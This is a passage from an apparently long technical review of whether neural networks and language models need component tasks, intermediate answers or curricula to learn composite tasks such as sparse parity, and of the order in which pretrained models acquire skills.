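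They proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, can learn the task from these sequences in a polynomial number of updates. With limited precision, learning most parities without the intermediate answers requires exponentially many gradient updates. In their experiments, a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, easily learned the 32-bit task with intermediate answers but had learned nothing without them after more than two million steps.

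Their main theorem covers far more than parity. A circuit of simple logic gates, each combining a few earlier results, can carry out any polynomial-time calculation. If the training data include every gate's output, the network can learn the whole calculation efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these calculations cannot be learned efficiently from inputs and final answers alone. This is a stronger form of the necessity claim than parity can provide, because Gaussian elimination solves parity without the intermediate results. However, whoever prepares the data must already know the circuit.

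In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended the parity result to a one-layer transformer that writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back, a process called chain of thought. They proved that if training supplies the correct earlier steps at each point, the model learns parity in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than n² examples.

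In the proof, the signal comes from the gradient for each intermediate answer. This gradient contains terms that multiply the answer by two candidate inputs and add up the products over all examples. The product is always 1 for the correct pair of inputs, but for any other pair it is +1 or −1 about equally often, so the sum nearly cancels. With 100,000 examples, the sum is 100,000 for the correct pair and typically a few hundred for a wrong pair.

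Training is harder if the model must continue from its own earlier steps, because one untrained step makes all the later ones meaningless. Kim and Suzuki added a check that blanks out everything after a step whose output is still uninformative. The network then learns one level of the tree per update, so 32 relevant bits take five updates. The training data still include the correct intermediate answers, and the loss compares the model's answers with them.

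The experiment compared four versions of training on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits. The version without intermediate answers failed completely. A second version included the intermediate answers in its loss but had neither the supplied steps nor the check. It improved on some steps, but its final answers never beat chance. The other two versions, one with the supplied steps and one with the check, both solved the task. So intermediate answers made the task learnable only when training also stopped early errors from spreading.

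### Staged rewards

In the proofs on intermediate answers, the training data include the correct steps. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, instead study reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs without showing it the correct ones. They treat reasoning as a path through a tree. At each of k steps the model chooses among roughly n options, which are all equally likely at first. The decision to stop is one more choice, so the model starts with around a 1 in n^(k+1) chance of following the whole correct path.

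In the parity version, each choice selects a bit to include. A wrong path still produces the right final bit half the time, so choosing the correct first bit raises the chance of a reward very slightly above one half. The number of examples needed again grows as the inverse square of that small increase. Bu and colleagues proved that direct training in their setting needs at least about n^(2k+2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

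Staged training needs at most about (k + 1)n² examples. One version rewards the model for a correct result after one step, then after two, and so on. The other gives the model most of the correct path as a hint and shortens the hint at each stage. In both, the model learns only one new choice at a time, and the right choice raises its chance of a reward by about 1/(2n).

| Three relevant bits out of eight | Direct training | Staged training |
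|---|---|---|
| Formula, ignoring constants | 8⁸ ≈ 16.8 million | 4 × 8² = 256 |
| Examples used in the experiment | 1,600,076 | 76 |

The theorem assumes that the model can already perform each basic operation, such as combining two bits, and that training does not disturb this ability. The model learns only which bits to select and in what order. The theorem therefore does not address how a model acquires the basic operations.

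Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that, with a curriculum, the starting model needs a reasonable chance of completing only a short block of the solution, rather than all of it. This requirement is much weaker, because a model that gets each step right half the time will complete a four-step block about once in 16 attempts, but a 40-step solution only about once in a trillion.

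Training in stages is not always necessary. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that a model can learn from final rewards alone if each correct step already gives it a large enough advantage. Otherwise, learning may take exponential time.

The gains are far smaller on more realistic problems than in the parity experiment. Bu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, measured its success rate when it was allowed from 1 to 256 attempts per problem, and averaged the results. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the average was 36.0% with direct training and 40.5% and 42.6% with the two staged methods. On a set of mathematics problems, one staged method scored about two percentage points higher than direct training and the other scored two and a half points lower. A likely reason for the smaller gains is that a pretrained model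 can already solve many of the problems some of the time, rather than starting with random choices.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from easy-to-hard order over random sampling when training language models on synthetic deduction problems. Random sampling can still include the easier problems, so this is evidence against the value of careful ordering, but not against the value of easy material. The theorem on mixed chain lengths would lead us to expect this result.

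### Components, not junk

The networks in these proofs keep using what they learned from the easier material. A network that learned from sparse strings which bits are relevant still needs those bits to compute the parity of a balanced string. The layers that learned one-step and two-step chains perform those steps inside every longer chain, and a model trained on intermediate answers produces them each time it solves a problem. Together with the lower bounds for training without help, this is good evidence that some tasks must be built from components, at least for the learners the bounds cover, but it doesn't support the junk claim.

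In Cornacchia and Mossel's experiment, the network first fitted the sparse strings with a rule that was no better than chance on balanced strings, and later replaced that rule. This is the closest thing to a discarded step, but their proof does not depend on the rule. The proof uses sparse strings only to train the first layer, which finds the relevant bits, and trains the second layer on balanced strings.

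None of these theorems proves the junk claim, which would require showing that a network fails without some task that contributes nothing to the final solution. The Hamming mixtures are slight evidence against the claim, since learning the parity of S does not help a network find the separate bits in T.

Intermediate answers also weaken the case for broad training on separate skills. Wies and colleagues never trained their network on two-bit parities as a separate task. The parities appeared only within worked solutions to the full problem. A developer with enough worked solutions might therefore need far fewer separate exercises. But producing them takes a lot of effort, and nobody has them for an unsolved problem. It is also unclear how complete they must be. In the parity proof, the number of intermediate answers grows with the length of the input, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether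 a small fixed number would give a similar advantage.

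## Experiments that withhold component tasks from small networks

Small networks trained on artificial tasks are useful for testing whether a component task is necessary, because the researcher knows what the components are and can repeat the experiment dozens of times. In one such experiment, every network failed without the components. In others, networks only took longer, or learned the composite task before its components.

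### A parity task with removable components

Michaud and colleagues designed a task called compositional multitask sparse parity, in which each input consists of control bits, which specify the task to solve, and random task bits. Each control bit has its own hidden subset of the task bits, and the subsets don't overlap. If one control bit is on, the label is the parity of that bit's subset. If several are on, the label is the parity of their subsets combined.

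The example below has three control bits and nine task bits. The hidden subsets are bits 1, 5 and 8 for the first control bit, bits 2, 3 and 9 for the second, and bits 4, 6 and 7 for the third. The task bits are 101100110 in every row.

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 5, 8 | 1, 0, 1 | even |
| 010 | 2, 3, 9 | 0, 1, 0 | odd |
| 110 | 1, 5, 8, 2, 3, 9 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | odd |
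| 111 | all nine | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | odd |

The first two rows are component tasks and the last two are composite tasks. Anyone who can solve the components can work out the third row without looking at the bits again, because an even count plus an odd count is always odd.

The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four bits in each subset. The composite task, with all four control bits on, was therefore the parity of 16 of the 64 task bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four component tasks and the composite task, and another 40 on the composite task alone. The networks in each group differed only in their random seeds.

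Of the 40 networks trained with the component tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. None of the 40 trained without the components did so, although they saw more examples of the composite task, which made up only a fifth of the first group's data.

Two billion examples were probably too few for the second group. By the rough estimate given earlier, detecting a 16-bit parity among 64 bits takes hundreds of trillions of examples, so a run ten times as long would probably have failed too. A 4-bit parity takes only hundreds of thousands. The experiment agrees with the lower bounds, and together they make a good case for the necessity claim on this task. However, 13 of the 40 networks that had the components still failed.

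Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong, since developers in many domains can train a narrow model directly. Their broad dataset was also broad only in a limited sense. It added just four tasks, all components of the target task, so the experiment has no bearing on the junk claim.

### What a network gains from the components

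To explain the result, Michaud and colleagues propose that the first hidden layer learns to compute the four small parities, and the second then computes the parity of those four results. The network never has to find 16 bits at once, and its last step is about as hard as another 4-bit parity.

If this were the whole explanation, a network with one hidden layer would gain nothing from the component tasks, because it has no second hidden layer to combine the results. Michaud and colleagues also trained networks of this kind.

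| Training data | Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters | Networks that learned the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite only | 2 | 128 | 25,602 | 0 of 40 |
| Components and composite | 2 | 128 | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| Components and composite | 1 | 128 | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| Components and composite | 1 | 361 | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

Nearly half of the networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task. They learned more slowly than the deeper networks but still did far better than networks trained without the component tasks. Widening the single layer to match the deeper networks' parameter count did not close the gap in speed, so depth seems to help, as the explanation predicts. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some of the benefit of the component tasks must come from something other than later layers combining the results of earlier ones.

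They don't say what this other benefit is. The component tasks may help the network identify the relevant bits, as the easier terms do in a staircase function. Once the weights on the 16 relevant bits stand out from the other 48, the remaining problem is a parity of 16 known bits, which has only 65,536 possible inputs. Each appears hundreds of times during a successful run. A researcher could test this with four component tasks that cover the same 16 bits but overlap, so that their answers no longer add up to the composite. If networks still learned the composite, identifying the relevant bits would be enough.

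In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 32-bit strings to compute three parities at once: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 through 4. The network began to make progress on the third task just after it had mastered the first two, a pattern the paper calls the domino effect.

They then replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5, 6, 7 and 8, which was the same size and appeared equally often but was unrelated to the other two. The network took much longer to learn it. So the first two tasks helped because of what they had in common with the third, not just because they gave practice on parity. The control cannot show what the network reused, because the first two tasks supply both halves of the answer and also reveal the relevant bits. It also supports only the claim that related tasks speed up learning, since the network did eventually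 learn the unrelated parity. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 bits out of 32, few enough for gradient descent to succeed without help.

The control was necessary because the domino effect also occurs between unrelated tasks. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had learned the common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, although the difference in frequency might suggest ten times as long.

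Liu and colleagues explain this as competition for the network's updates. Many training methods rescale each parameter's step so that its size depends little on the size of the gradient. The direction of the step still depends on the sum of the gradients from all the tasks, and the common task contributes most of that sum. Once the network has learned the common task, its gradient shrinks to almost nothing and the rarer task determines the direction. In their simplified model, the network learns task i at the rate

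η p_i u_i / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀),

where p_i is the frequency of the task, u_i is the part still to be learned, η sets the overall speed and N₀ stands for wasted movement. Suppose the frequencies are 1 and 0.1 and nothing is wasted. At the start, the common task gets 1/1.1 of the progress, or 91%, and the rarer task gets 9%. When the common task is finished, the rarer one gets all of it.

Seeing one skill appear just after another is weak evidence that the second depended on the first, because the first may have been more common or easier to learn. To test whether the second skill depends on the first, a researcher has to remove or replace one of the tasks.

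### Failures that better methods overcame

Even when a network clearly fails to learn a task without training on its components, the failure may reflect the training methods of the time. The best example is a task from *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) that was designed to be hard for neural networks. Each input is a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white image containing three simple shapes called pentominoes, which may be rotated and may come in two sizes. The network has to decide whether all three are the same shape.

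The component tasks here are recognising each shape and comparing the results. Gülçehre and Bengio used a network with one part for each task. The first part processed the image in 64 small blocks and produced 11 numbers for each, one for every kind of shape and one for an empty block. The second part combined these numbers into a final answer. In one version, they trained the first part to identify the shape in each block. In the other, they trained the whole network on the final answers alone. The table gives the error on new images, where guessing would give 50%.

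| Training images | With shape labels | Without shape labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Without shape labels, a larger network reached 6.7% after a long search for good settings. Ordinary methods that lacked the two-part design, including decision trees and a standard image-recognition network, mostly stayed close to 50%.

Brief help with the shapes was enough for a network to learn the full task. Gülçehre and Bengio trained one network with shape labels for a single pass through 40,000 images, after which its error on new images was 39%. They then removed the shape labels and continued training on the final answers alone. By the eighteenth pass, the network made no errors. The early training with labels had put the parameters in a region from which ordinary training could find the solution.

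Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, showed that a network without shape labels could also succeed if it had more time or a different design, a question Gülçehre and Bengio had left open. They used a plain network with 98.5% fewer parameters and no special structure for finding shapes. They trained it with several newer techniques, including better starting values and batch normalisation, which keeps the outputs of each layer on a steady scale. Its error was 1% with 80,000 images, and it solved the task completely with 486,000. Their copy of the original network also began to improve after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

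The shape labels therefore made learning faster but were not necessary. The evidence that they were necessary had looked fairly strong in 2013, when Gülçehre and Bengio submitted their paper, because nearly all of the many methods tried had performed no better than chance.

Better techniques are unlikely to make the 16-bit parity learnable in the same way, because the lower bounds cover a wide range of ordinary networks and training runs. Nobody has proved a similar bound for pentominoes, and a partial solution to that task does better than chance. A network that can tell just one shape from the others can rule out a match in some images, which gives gradient descent something to improve. Most tasks outside theory also lack a proof of hardness, so a failure to learn one without its component tasks shows only that the methods tried were not good enough.

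Ramapuram and Webb then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs. In one version, each image contains eight symbols of up to four types, and the network has to decide whether every symbol can be paired with another of the same type. After 100 million examples, a standard image network with 21 million parameters averaged 79% accuracy. The researchers then designed a network with less than a twentieth as many parameters and gave it no labels for individual symbols. It reached 100% accuracy in all ten runs.

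This network sums local features across the whole image, which is close to counting the symbols of each type. Ramapuram and Webb had already checked that a simple network could easily solve the task from those counts. The design therefore supplied some of what the network might otherwise have learned from component tasks, much as Wei's grid did for multiplication. Designers can do this only if they already know roughly what the solution looks like.

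### When the composite comes first

If a network must master the component tasks to learn the composite task, it should learn the components first. Two studies found that this order can reverse when the proportions of the training data change.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, studied hierarchical sparse parity, which arranges parity tasks in trees. In the simplest version, the parent task is to compute the parity of two hidden bits. The parent is a component of a child task, which combines the parent's answer with the parity of two further bits using NAND, an operation that gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network receives the bits, a label for the task and the correct answer, but no information about how the tasks fit together.

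The researchers changed only how often the two kinds of task appeared. When child tasks were 1.1 times as common as parent tasks, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 comparisons. They learned the child first in 7 of the 96 when child tasks were twice as common, and in 73 when child tasks were five times as common.

Minniti and colleagues explain this with a simple relation. The time T needed to learn a computation is roughly

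T ∝ κ / p,

where p is the share of examples that require the computation and κ is its difficulty, given what the network has already learned. Learning a component lowers κ for the composite, but a high p can make up for a high κ. Suppose a child task is three times as hard as its parent when the network has learned neither. If the child is twice as common, the network will learn the parent first. If it is five times as common, the network will learn the child first.

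In a larger hierarchy of 60 tasks, a task's frequency affected learning time much more than its depth did. According to the fitted relation, a task half as common took about twice as long to learn, while each extra level of depth added only about 14% to the time. Minniti and colleagues conclude that depth has a "soft" effect, and that this result does not show that parent tasks are strict prerequisites.

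The NAND operation probably explains the contrast with the 16-bit parity, because learning just one of the two parities that go into it already lowers the loss. Before the network has learned anything, the best it can do is predict 1 with a probability of three-quarters, which gives an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it then learns one parity, the answer must be 1 whenever that parity is 0, which is half the time, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 otherwise. The average loss therefore falls to 0.5 bits. In a single run on a similar task, the loss fell to about half a bit early on, and the network needed roughly another 10,000 steps to learn the second half.

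Leap explains this in the same way. When the answer is written as a sum of parities, the NAND of two 2-bit parities contains each of them as a separate term, so its leap is 2, whereas the parity of all four bits has a leap of 4. A network can therefore learn the components from the composite task, even if the training data never present them separately. This also makes it harder to tell which skill came first, because a network may compute the parent's parity as part of the child task before it can answer questions about the parent. Minniti and colleagues did not establish which computations the networks used internally.

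Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, found a reversal of a different kind. They trained transformers to work out an unfamiliar task from examples in the input, without any change to the parameters. This ability is called in-context learning. The composite task was to compute

b^(a^x) mod 59,

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. If a is 2, b is 6 and x is 3, the first step gives 2³ = 8 and the second gives 6⁸ mod 59 = 4. The values of a and b changed from one sequence to the next, and the model had to infer them. Each sequence began with examples of the two component tasks, a^x mod 59 and b^x mod 59, and ended with examples of the composite.

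In one design, each sequence contained ten examples of each component followed by four of the composite. Models trained on these sequences learned the components first and the composite soon afterwards. In another design, each sequence contained four examples of each component followed by 16 of the composite. These models learned to solve the composite, given enough examples of it in the sequence, before they could solve either component.

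The second group had found another method, which was to infer the pattern from many composite examples and ignore the components. This method doesn't work for the first composite question in a sequence, where the component examples are the only evidence about a and b. The second group learned to answer that question only after learning the components.

Lee and colleagues tested which method the models relied on by giving them component examples that did not match the composite task that followed. Models trained with four composite examples per sequence failed completely. Those trained with 16 improved a little as they saw more composite examples, which suggests that they used a mix of both methods. The researchers could also read intermediate values, such as a^x, from the internal activity of models that used the components. They caution that this evidence is only correlational, since a model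 may hold a value without using it.

Whether the components were necessary depended on what the model had to do. Models without component examples in their sequences learned the composite task fairly well, but made more errors on new combinations of a and b. However, no model could reliably answer the first composite question without using the components, because the sequence contained no other information about a and b. Measuring only accuracy after many examples would not have shown this difference.

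### Help from tasks that are not components

In all these experiments, the helpful tasks were parts of the composite. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, studied tasks that are alike but not parts of one another. Each task is a rule for continuing a sequence of numbers:

q_t = a₁q_{t−1} + a₂q_{t−2} mod 127.

Starting from 1, 2, the rule with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1 gives 3, 5, 8, 13, and the rule with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3 gives 7, 20, 61. The model sees only the numbers, so it must infer the rule before it can predict the next number.

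Models trained on all the rules together could learn no more than three or four (the paper gives both figures), even with six layers or a much greater width. The researchers then started with two rules and added another whenever accuracy reached 95%, keeping the earlier rules in the training data. With this curriculum, a two-layer model learned five rules and a four-layer model learned ten.

Order also mattered when the researchers hid a tenth of the numbers. A four-layer model trained on two rules at once failed to learn both within 1,200 passes through the data. It exceeded 98% accuracy when it learned the rules one after the other, or when it learned both from complete sequences before the researchers began hiding numbers. The pentomino network began to improve only after 1,000 passes, so the model that failed might have succeeded with longer training.

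The benefit of order seems to conflict with the k-fold composition experiments, where an even mixture of short and long chains worked without staging. This is possibly because the recurrence rules, unlike the chains, are all about equally difficult. A mixture of them contains no easier rules to learn first, so the researchers have to create a starting point by holding some rules back.

Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of data for each of two rules. Each rule has 16,129 possible examples, one for every pair of starting numbers. A model trained on 30% of the first rule's examples alone failed on new sequences, but it succeeded on that rule when the researchers added half of the second rule's examples. Adding a small amount of data from another rule could also hurt performance. The model learned the second rule from 30% of its examples alone, but failed when the researchers added 5%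 of the first rule's examples.

The successful combination comes closer to supporting the junk claim than any other result in these experiments. Training on the second rule made the first learnable from a fixed set of examples, even though someone who wanted a model only for the first rule would have no use for the second. But both rules require the model to represent the numbers from 0 to 126, multiply and add them, and take the remainder. If the second rule helped by giving the model more practice at this shared arithmetic, the model still uses what it gained, and only the particular values of a₁ and a₂ are junk. More examples of the first rule would presumably have given it the same practice.

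## The order in which language models acquire skills

Language models learn most of their skills from text that nobody has sorted into component and composite tasks. Some open models are published with checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during pretraining, which researchers can test to find out when a skill appeared. Simple skills usually appear before combinations of them, and different models learn them in a similar order. A curriculum effect would produce this order, but combinations could also appear later just because they are rarer in the text or leave more room for error. Experiments that prevent a model from learning an early skill are a better test of whether later skills depend on it.

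### The quanta hypothesis

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an account of skill learning that does not rely on a curriculum effect. They suggest that a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Well-trained models learn the quanta in order of how much each one improves prediction, which depends mainly on how often it is needed in the text.

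The hypothesis also assumes that these frequencies follow a power law. If the quanta are numbered from the most to the least common, the share of predictions that call for quantum k is

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes avoidable errors on every prediction that calls for a later one. Adding up the shares of those predictions gives an avoidable loss of roughly

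L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^(−α).

Each new quantum suddenly improves the predictions that need it, but the loss averaged over many quanta falls smoothly. The hypothesis can therefore explain why some abilities appear abruptly in larger models even though the overall loss falls predictably. For Pythia, a family of open language models, α is about 0.083, so the tenth quantum would be about one-twelfth as common as the first. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, it would also take about 12 times as long to learn.

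Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 unrelated parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, generally starting with the more frequent ones, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. They took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same underlying skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, against a predicted 1.08, but the method's margin of error is at least 0.2. On most tokens, the loss also improved at several model sizes, not just one. They suggest that these tokens need several quanta, but acknowledge that learning may be gradual.

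A more important weakness here is that the hypothesis treats the quanta as independent. If they were, broad training could not help with any one skill. Removing everything else from the training data would make the skill's own examples more frequent, so the model would learn it sooner. Michaud's later work on compositional parity shows that the assumption of independence is false for at least one artificial task, since networks learned a 16-bit parity only alongside its components. The 2023 paper already acknowledges that arranging quanta in a hierarchy of dependencies might make more sense.

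### An implicit curriculum in pretraining

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for signs of such a hierarchy in real language models. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills emerge during pretraining in a compositional order that is stable across models. They wrote 91 short tasks, of which 53 are simple and 38 are composite. The simple tasks include copying a string, forming plurals, translating words, naming capital cities and doing arithmetic. The composite tasks chain simple operations together, as in these examples:

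| Operations | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Add "-ing", then change to capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Translate from Spanish, then reverse the letters | hola | olleh |
| Change to lower case, then give the first letter | AFGHANISTAN | a |

The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, and counted only exact matches as correct. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison. The models came from four families, had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, and differed in their training data. For example, one 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a mixture weighted towards code, and another of the same size on a mixture weighted towards ordinary language.

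Liu, Sun and colleagues compared pairs of models using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It averaged .81 across 45 pairs and ranged from .64 to .93. Copying and simple coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to) came early in every model. Changing between capitals and lower case came next, followed by plurals and verb forms, then tasks that require knowledge, such as translation. Most of the composite and more difficult tasks came last.

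The hypothesis also predicts that no composite task will emerge before its components. This held in 54 of 76 cases, or 71%. In 19 cases, called weak inversions, the composite emerged before one of its components. In the other three, called strong inversions, it emerged before both.

All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter, and the test's design may explain them. The separate test of this skill uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks use single words. The separate test may therefore be harder than the corresponding step in the composite tasks.

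However, some of the 54 agreements may be weak evidence for the hypothesis. A tie counts as agreement, and ties are likely with so few checkpoints. When comparing models, the researchers treated any task that a model never learned as if it had emerged just after training ended. If they did the same when counting inversions, a composite that never emerged would have automatically counted as agreement. This may have happened fairly often, because accuracy on composites that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training.

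The agreement between models also depends on using an absolute threshold. Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, under which a task emerges when the model reaches a chosen fraction of its own best accuracy on that task. The average correlation between models was then only about .5, and the lowest for any pair was .08.

They argue that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. A model that never exceeds 10% on a task passes the halfway mark at 5%, when it still can't do the task. This objection is reasonable, but absolute thresholds can also mislead. A model can reach 80% on a task late because it starts learning the task late, or because its accuracy rises slowly and levels off not far above 80%. So some of the agreement may reflect which tasks are hard rather than when models begin to learn them.

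### School mathematics

Another way to decide which skills should come first is to use a school curriculum. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, 2024) introduced MathCAMPS, a test of 44 skills from the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum that most American states use. Its 4,900 problems cover kindergarten to eighth grade. A program generated each problem in symbols, and a language model turned it into words. The researchers then checked that translating the words back into symbols gave the same answer. Because the problems were new, models could not have memorised them from the internet.

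The researchers tested checkpoints of the open models Pythia 12B, Amber and OLMo 2 7B. On average, the models learned skills from earlier grades sooner, although nobody had arranged their training data by grade. Mishra and colleagues suggest that skills may build on one another in the human reasoning that the models were trained on.

Individual skills often departed from the school order, however. Pupils learn to evaluate exponents in sixth grade, but the models learned this very quickly, probably because a model can memorise the small powers that the test uses. It can recall that 2³ is 8 without multiplying anything. The models also learned to add decimals well before fractions. A sum such as 0.28 + 0.45 looks much like 28 + 45, whereas 7/3 + 2/5 requires a common denominator:

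7/3 + 2/5 = 35/15 + 6/15 = 41/15.

Even within one grade, harder arithmetic did not always make a problem harder for the models. They did better at sums of up to four two-digit numbers than at word problems with easier arithmetic.

Accuracy on every skill rose smoothly, so the boundary between having a skill and lacking it looks rather arbitrary, and emergence times depend on where a researcher draws it. The quanta hypothesis could still be true, since a word problem may need many quanta that the model learns at different times.

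### Why order does not prove dependence

A skill depends on an earlier one, in the sense that matters here, if learning the earlier skill makes the later one easier to learn. A composite task would usually emerge after its components even if no such dependence existed, because it offers more opportunities for error. If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The gap grows with the number of steps:

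| Accuracy on each step | Both of two steps right | All of five steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% |

Suppose the threshold is 80%. A component task emerges when the model's accuracy on it reaches 80%, but a two-step composite emerges only when accuracy on each step reaches about 89%, and a five-step composite only when it reaches about 96%. Composites would emerge later even if the model had learned their steps from entirely separate text and gained nothing from practice on the component tasks, as long as accuracy on the steps and on the component tasks improved at the same rate.

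A better test would compare the model's accuracy on the composite task with the product of its accuracies on the component tasks at each checkpoint. If the two match throughout training, errors compounding across steps are enough to explain the delay. If accuracy on the composite task lags well behind the product, the model probably has to learn separately how to combine the steps.

Liu, Sun and colleagues did not report this comparison, but they did try to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training from the accuracy curves of tasks that the model represented in a similar way. They measured similarity by averaging the model's internal activity just before it gave correct answers to each task and comparing the averages. The predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average when they used all the other tasks, and by about 24 points when they used only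 the simple tasks.

They conclude that composites share something that their components don't explain. This might be a general skill of joining steps together, but chained errors could produce much the same pattern. The simple tasks predicted the shape of the curves almost as well as the full set did. The average R², which here measures shape and ignores the overall level, fell only from .75 to .69. So most of the lost precision may have been in the level of the curves, and chained errors would lower accuracy on a composite below what the curves of simple tasks suggest.

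### Common skills come first

How often a skill appears in the training data can also determine when a model learns it. Capitalised words are common on the internet, but few pages translate a word from Spanish and then reverse it. A model that learned skills strictly by frequency would learn many composites after their components, whether or not the components helped. Minniti and colleagues' experiments with trees of parity tasks suggest that this is a serious problem, because frequency affected learning time much more than depth did.

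*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of task frequency in language models by adding two artificial tasks to ordinary pretraining text. In one, the model saw two of 100 arbitrary tokens and had to predict how they compared in a hidden ranking. The other was addition modulo a fixed number. The researchers held back half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing, so memorising the training examples was not enough.

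The OLMo models trained for this experiment had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. The most frequent version of a task appeared about a thousand times in every batch of training data, and the rarest about once in every ten batches. The models learned the comparison task sooner when it was more common. The task and its logical parts stayed the same, so only its frequency could have changed its place in the order in which the models learned tasks.

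Large models also learned rare tasks that small ones did not. Huang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting in small models. A small model improves slightly when it trains on an example of the rare task, but updates from more common material overwrite the improvement before the next example arrives. To test this, they varied only the spacing of the examples and kept the total number the same. Some models trained on one example in every batch, while others trained on 100 in every hundredth batch. Models with longer gaps did worse.

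They also studied a simplified network that has room for only a limited number of features, which are patterns that help with a task. They proved that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, calculated as

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to the task.

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has features with importance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A rare task makes up the other 10%, and its main feature has importance 0.8. Multiplying importance by share of the data gives utilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 for the common task and 0.08 for the rare one. A network with room for three features will learn all three of the common task's features, including one that hardly matters. It will learn nothing about the rare task until it has room for a fourth.

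In this account, a skill appears late because other training material competes with it, and adding more of that material lengthens the delay. A developer who wants a model to learn a rare skill might do better to add examples of that skill, which Huang and colleagues suggest could be more efficient than training a larger model. But their artificial tasks were unlike anything in the surrounding text, so the model could not have learned useful component skills from it. When a hard task does have components that are common in the text, competition and curriculum effects may both occur.

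They also argue that memorisation can help a model to generalise, because a model that retains examples for longer can combine evidence from many of them into a rule. If so, a model may memorise some examples, use them to learn a rule, and then discard them. But these would be examples of the task being learned, so they would not show that a model needs unrelated facts.

### Blocking an early skill

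Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that language models acquire syntax at about the time the loss falls abruptly. They then suppressed the learning of syntax during training.

In arithmetic, the same approach has revealed a dependence that runs against the logic of the task. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000, such as

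349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740.

Carries move from right to left, so a pupil starts with the units. The transformers learned the digits in the opposite order, from the thousands to the units. They did so even when the researchers reversed the answers (1740 became 0471), so that they had to write the units digit first.

The researchers then replaced the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The examples still contained everything needed to work out the other digits. Yet after 400,000 steps, twice the length of a normal run, the error on most digits was still around 90%, the same as for guessing. Randomising the hundreds digit also made the lower digits hard to learn. When the answers were in the usual order, the models either failed to learn the lower digits or took much longer.

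Zhao and colleagues explain the order by correlations in the data. The hundreds digit of each of the four numbers gives a rough indication of the total. The units digits resemble a parity task, since knowing three of them doesn't help predict the last digit of the total. The models behaved as if they were estimating the total more and more precisely. Their errors followed a bell curve around the correct answer, and the curve narrowed as training went on.

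This experiment comes closer to supporting the junk claim than anything in the observational studies. Someone who wanted a model to give only the last digit of a sum would have no use for the thousands digit, but the network seemed to need to learn it first. One weakness of the experiment is that a random digit is impossible to predict, so it adds noise to the gradient as well as removing a useful first step. Training on answers with the thousands digit deleted would separate the two effects. Other training methods might succeed, as they eventually did with the pentominoes.

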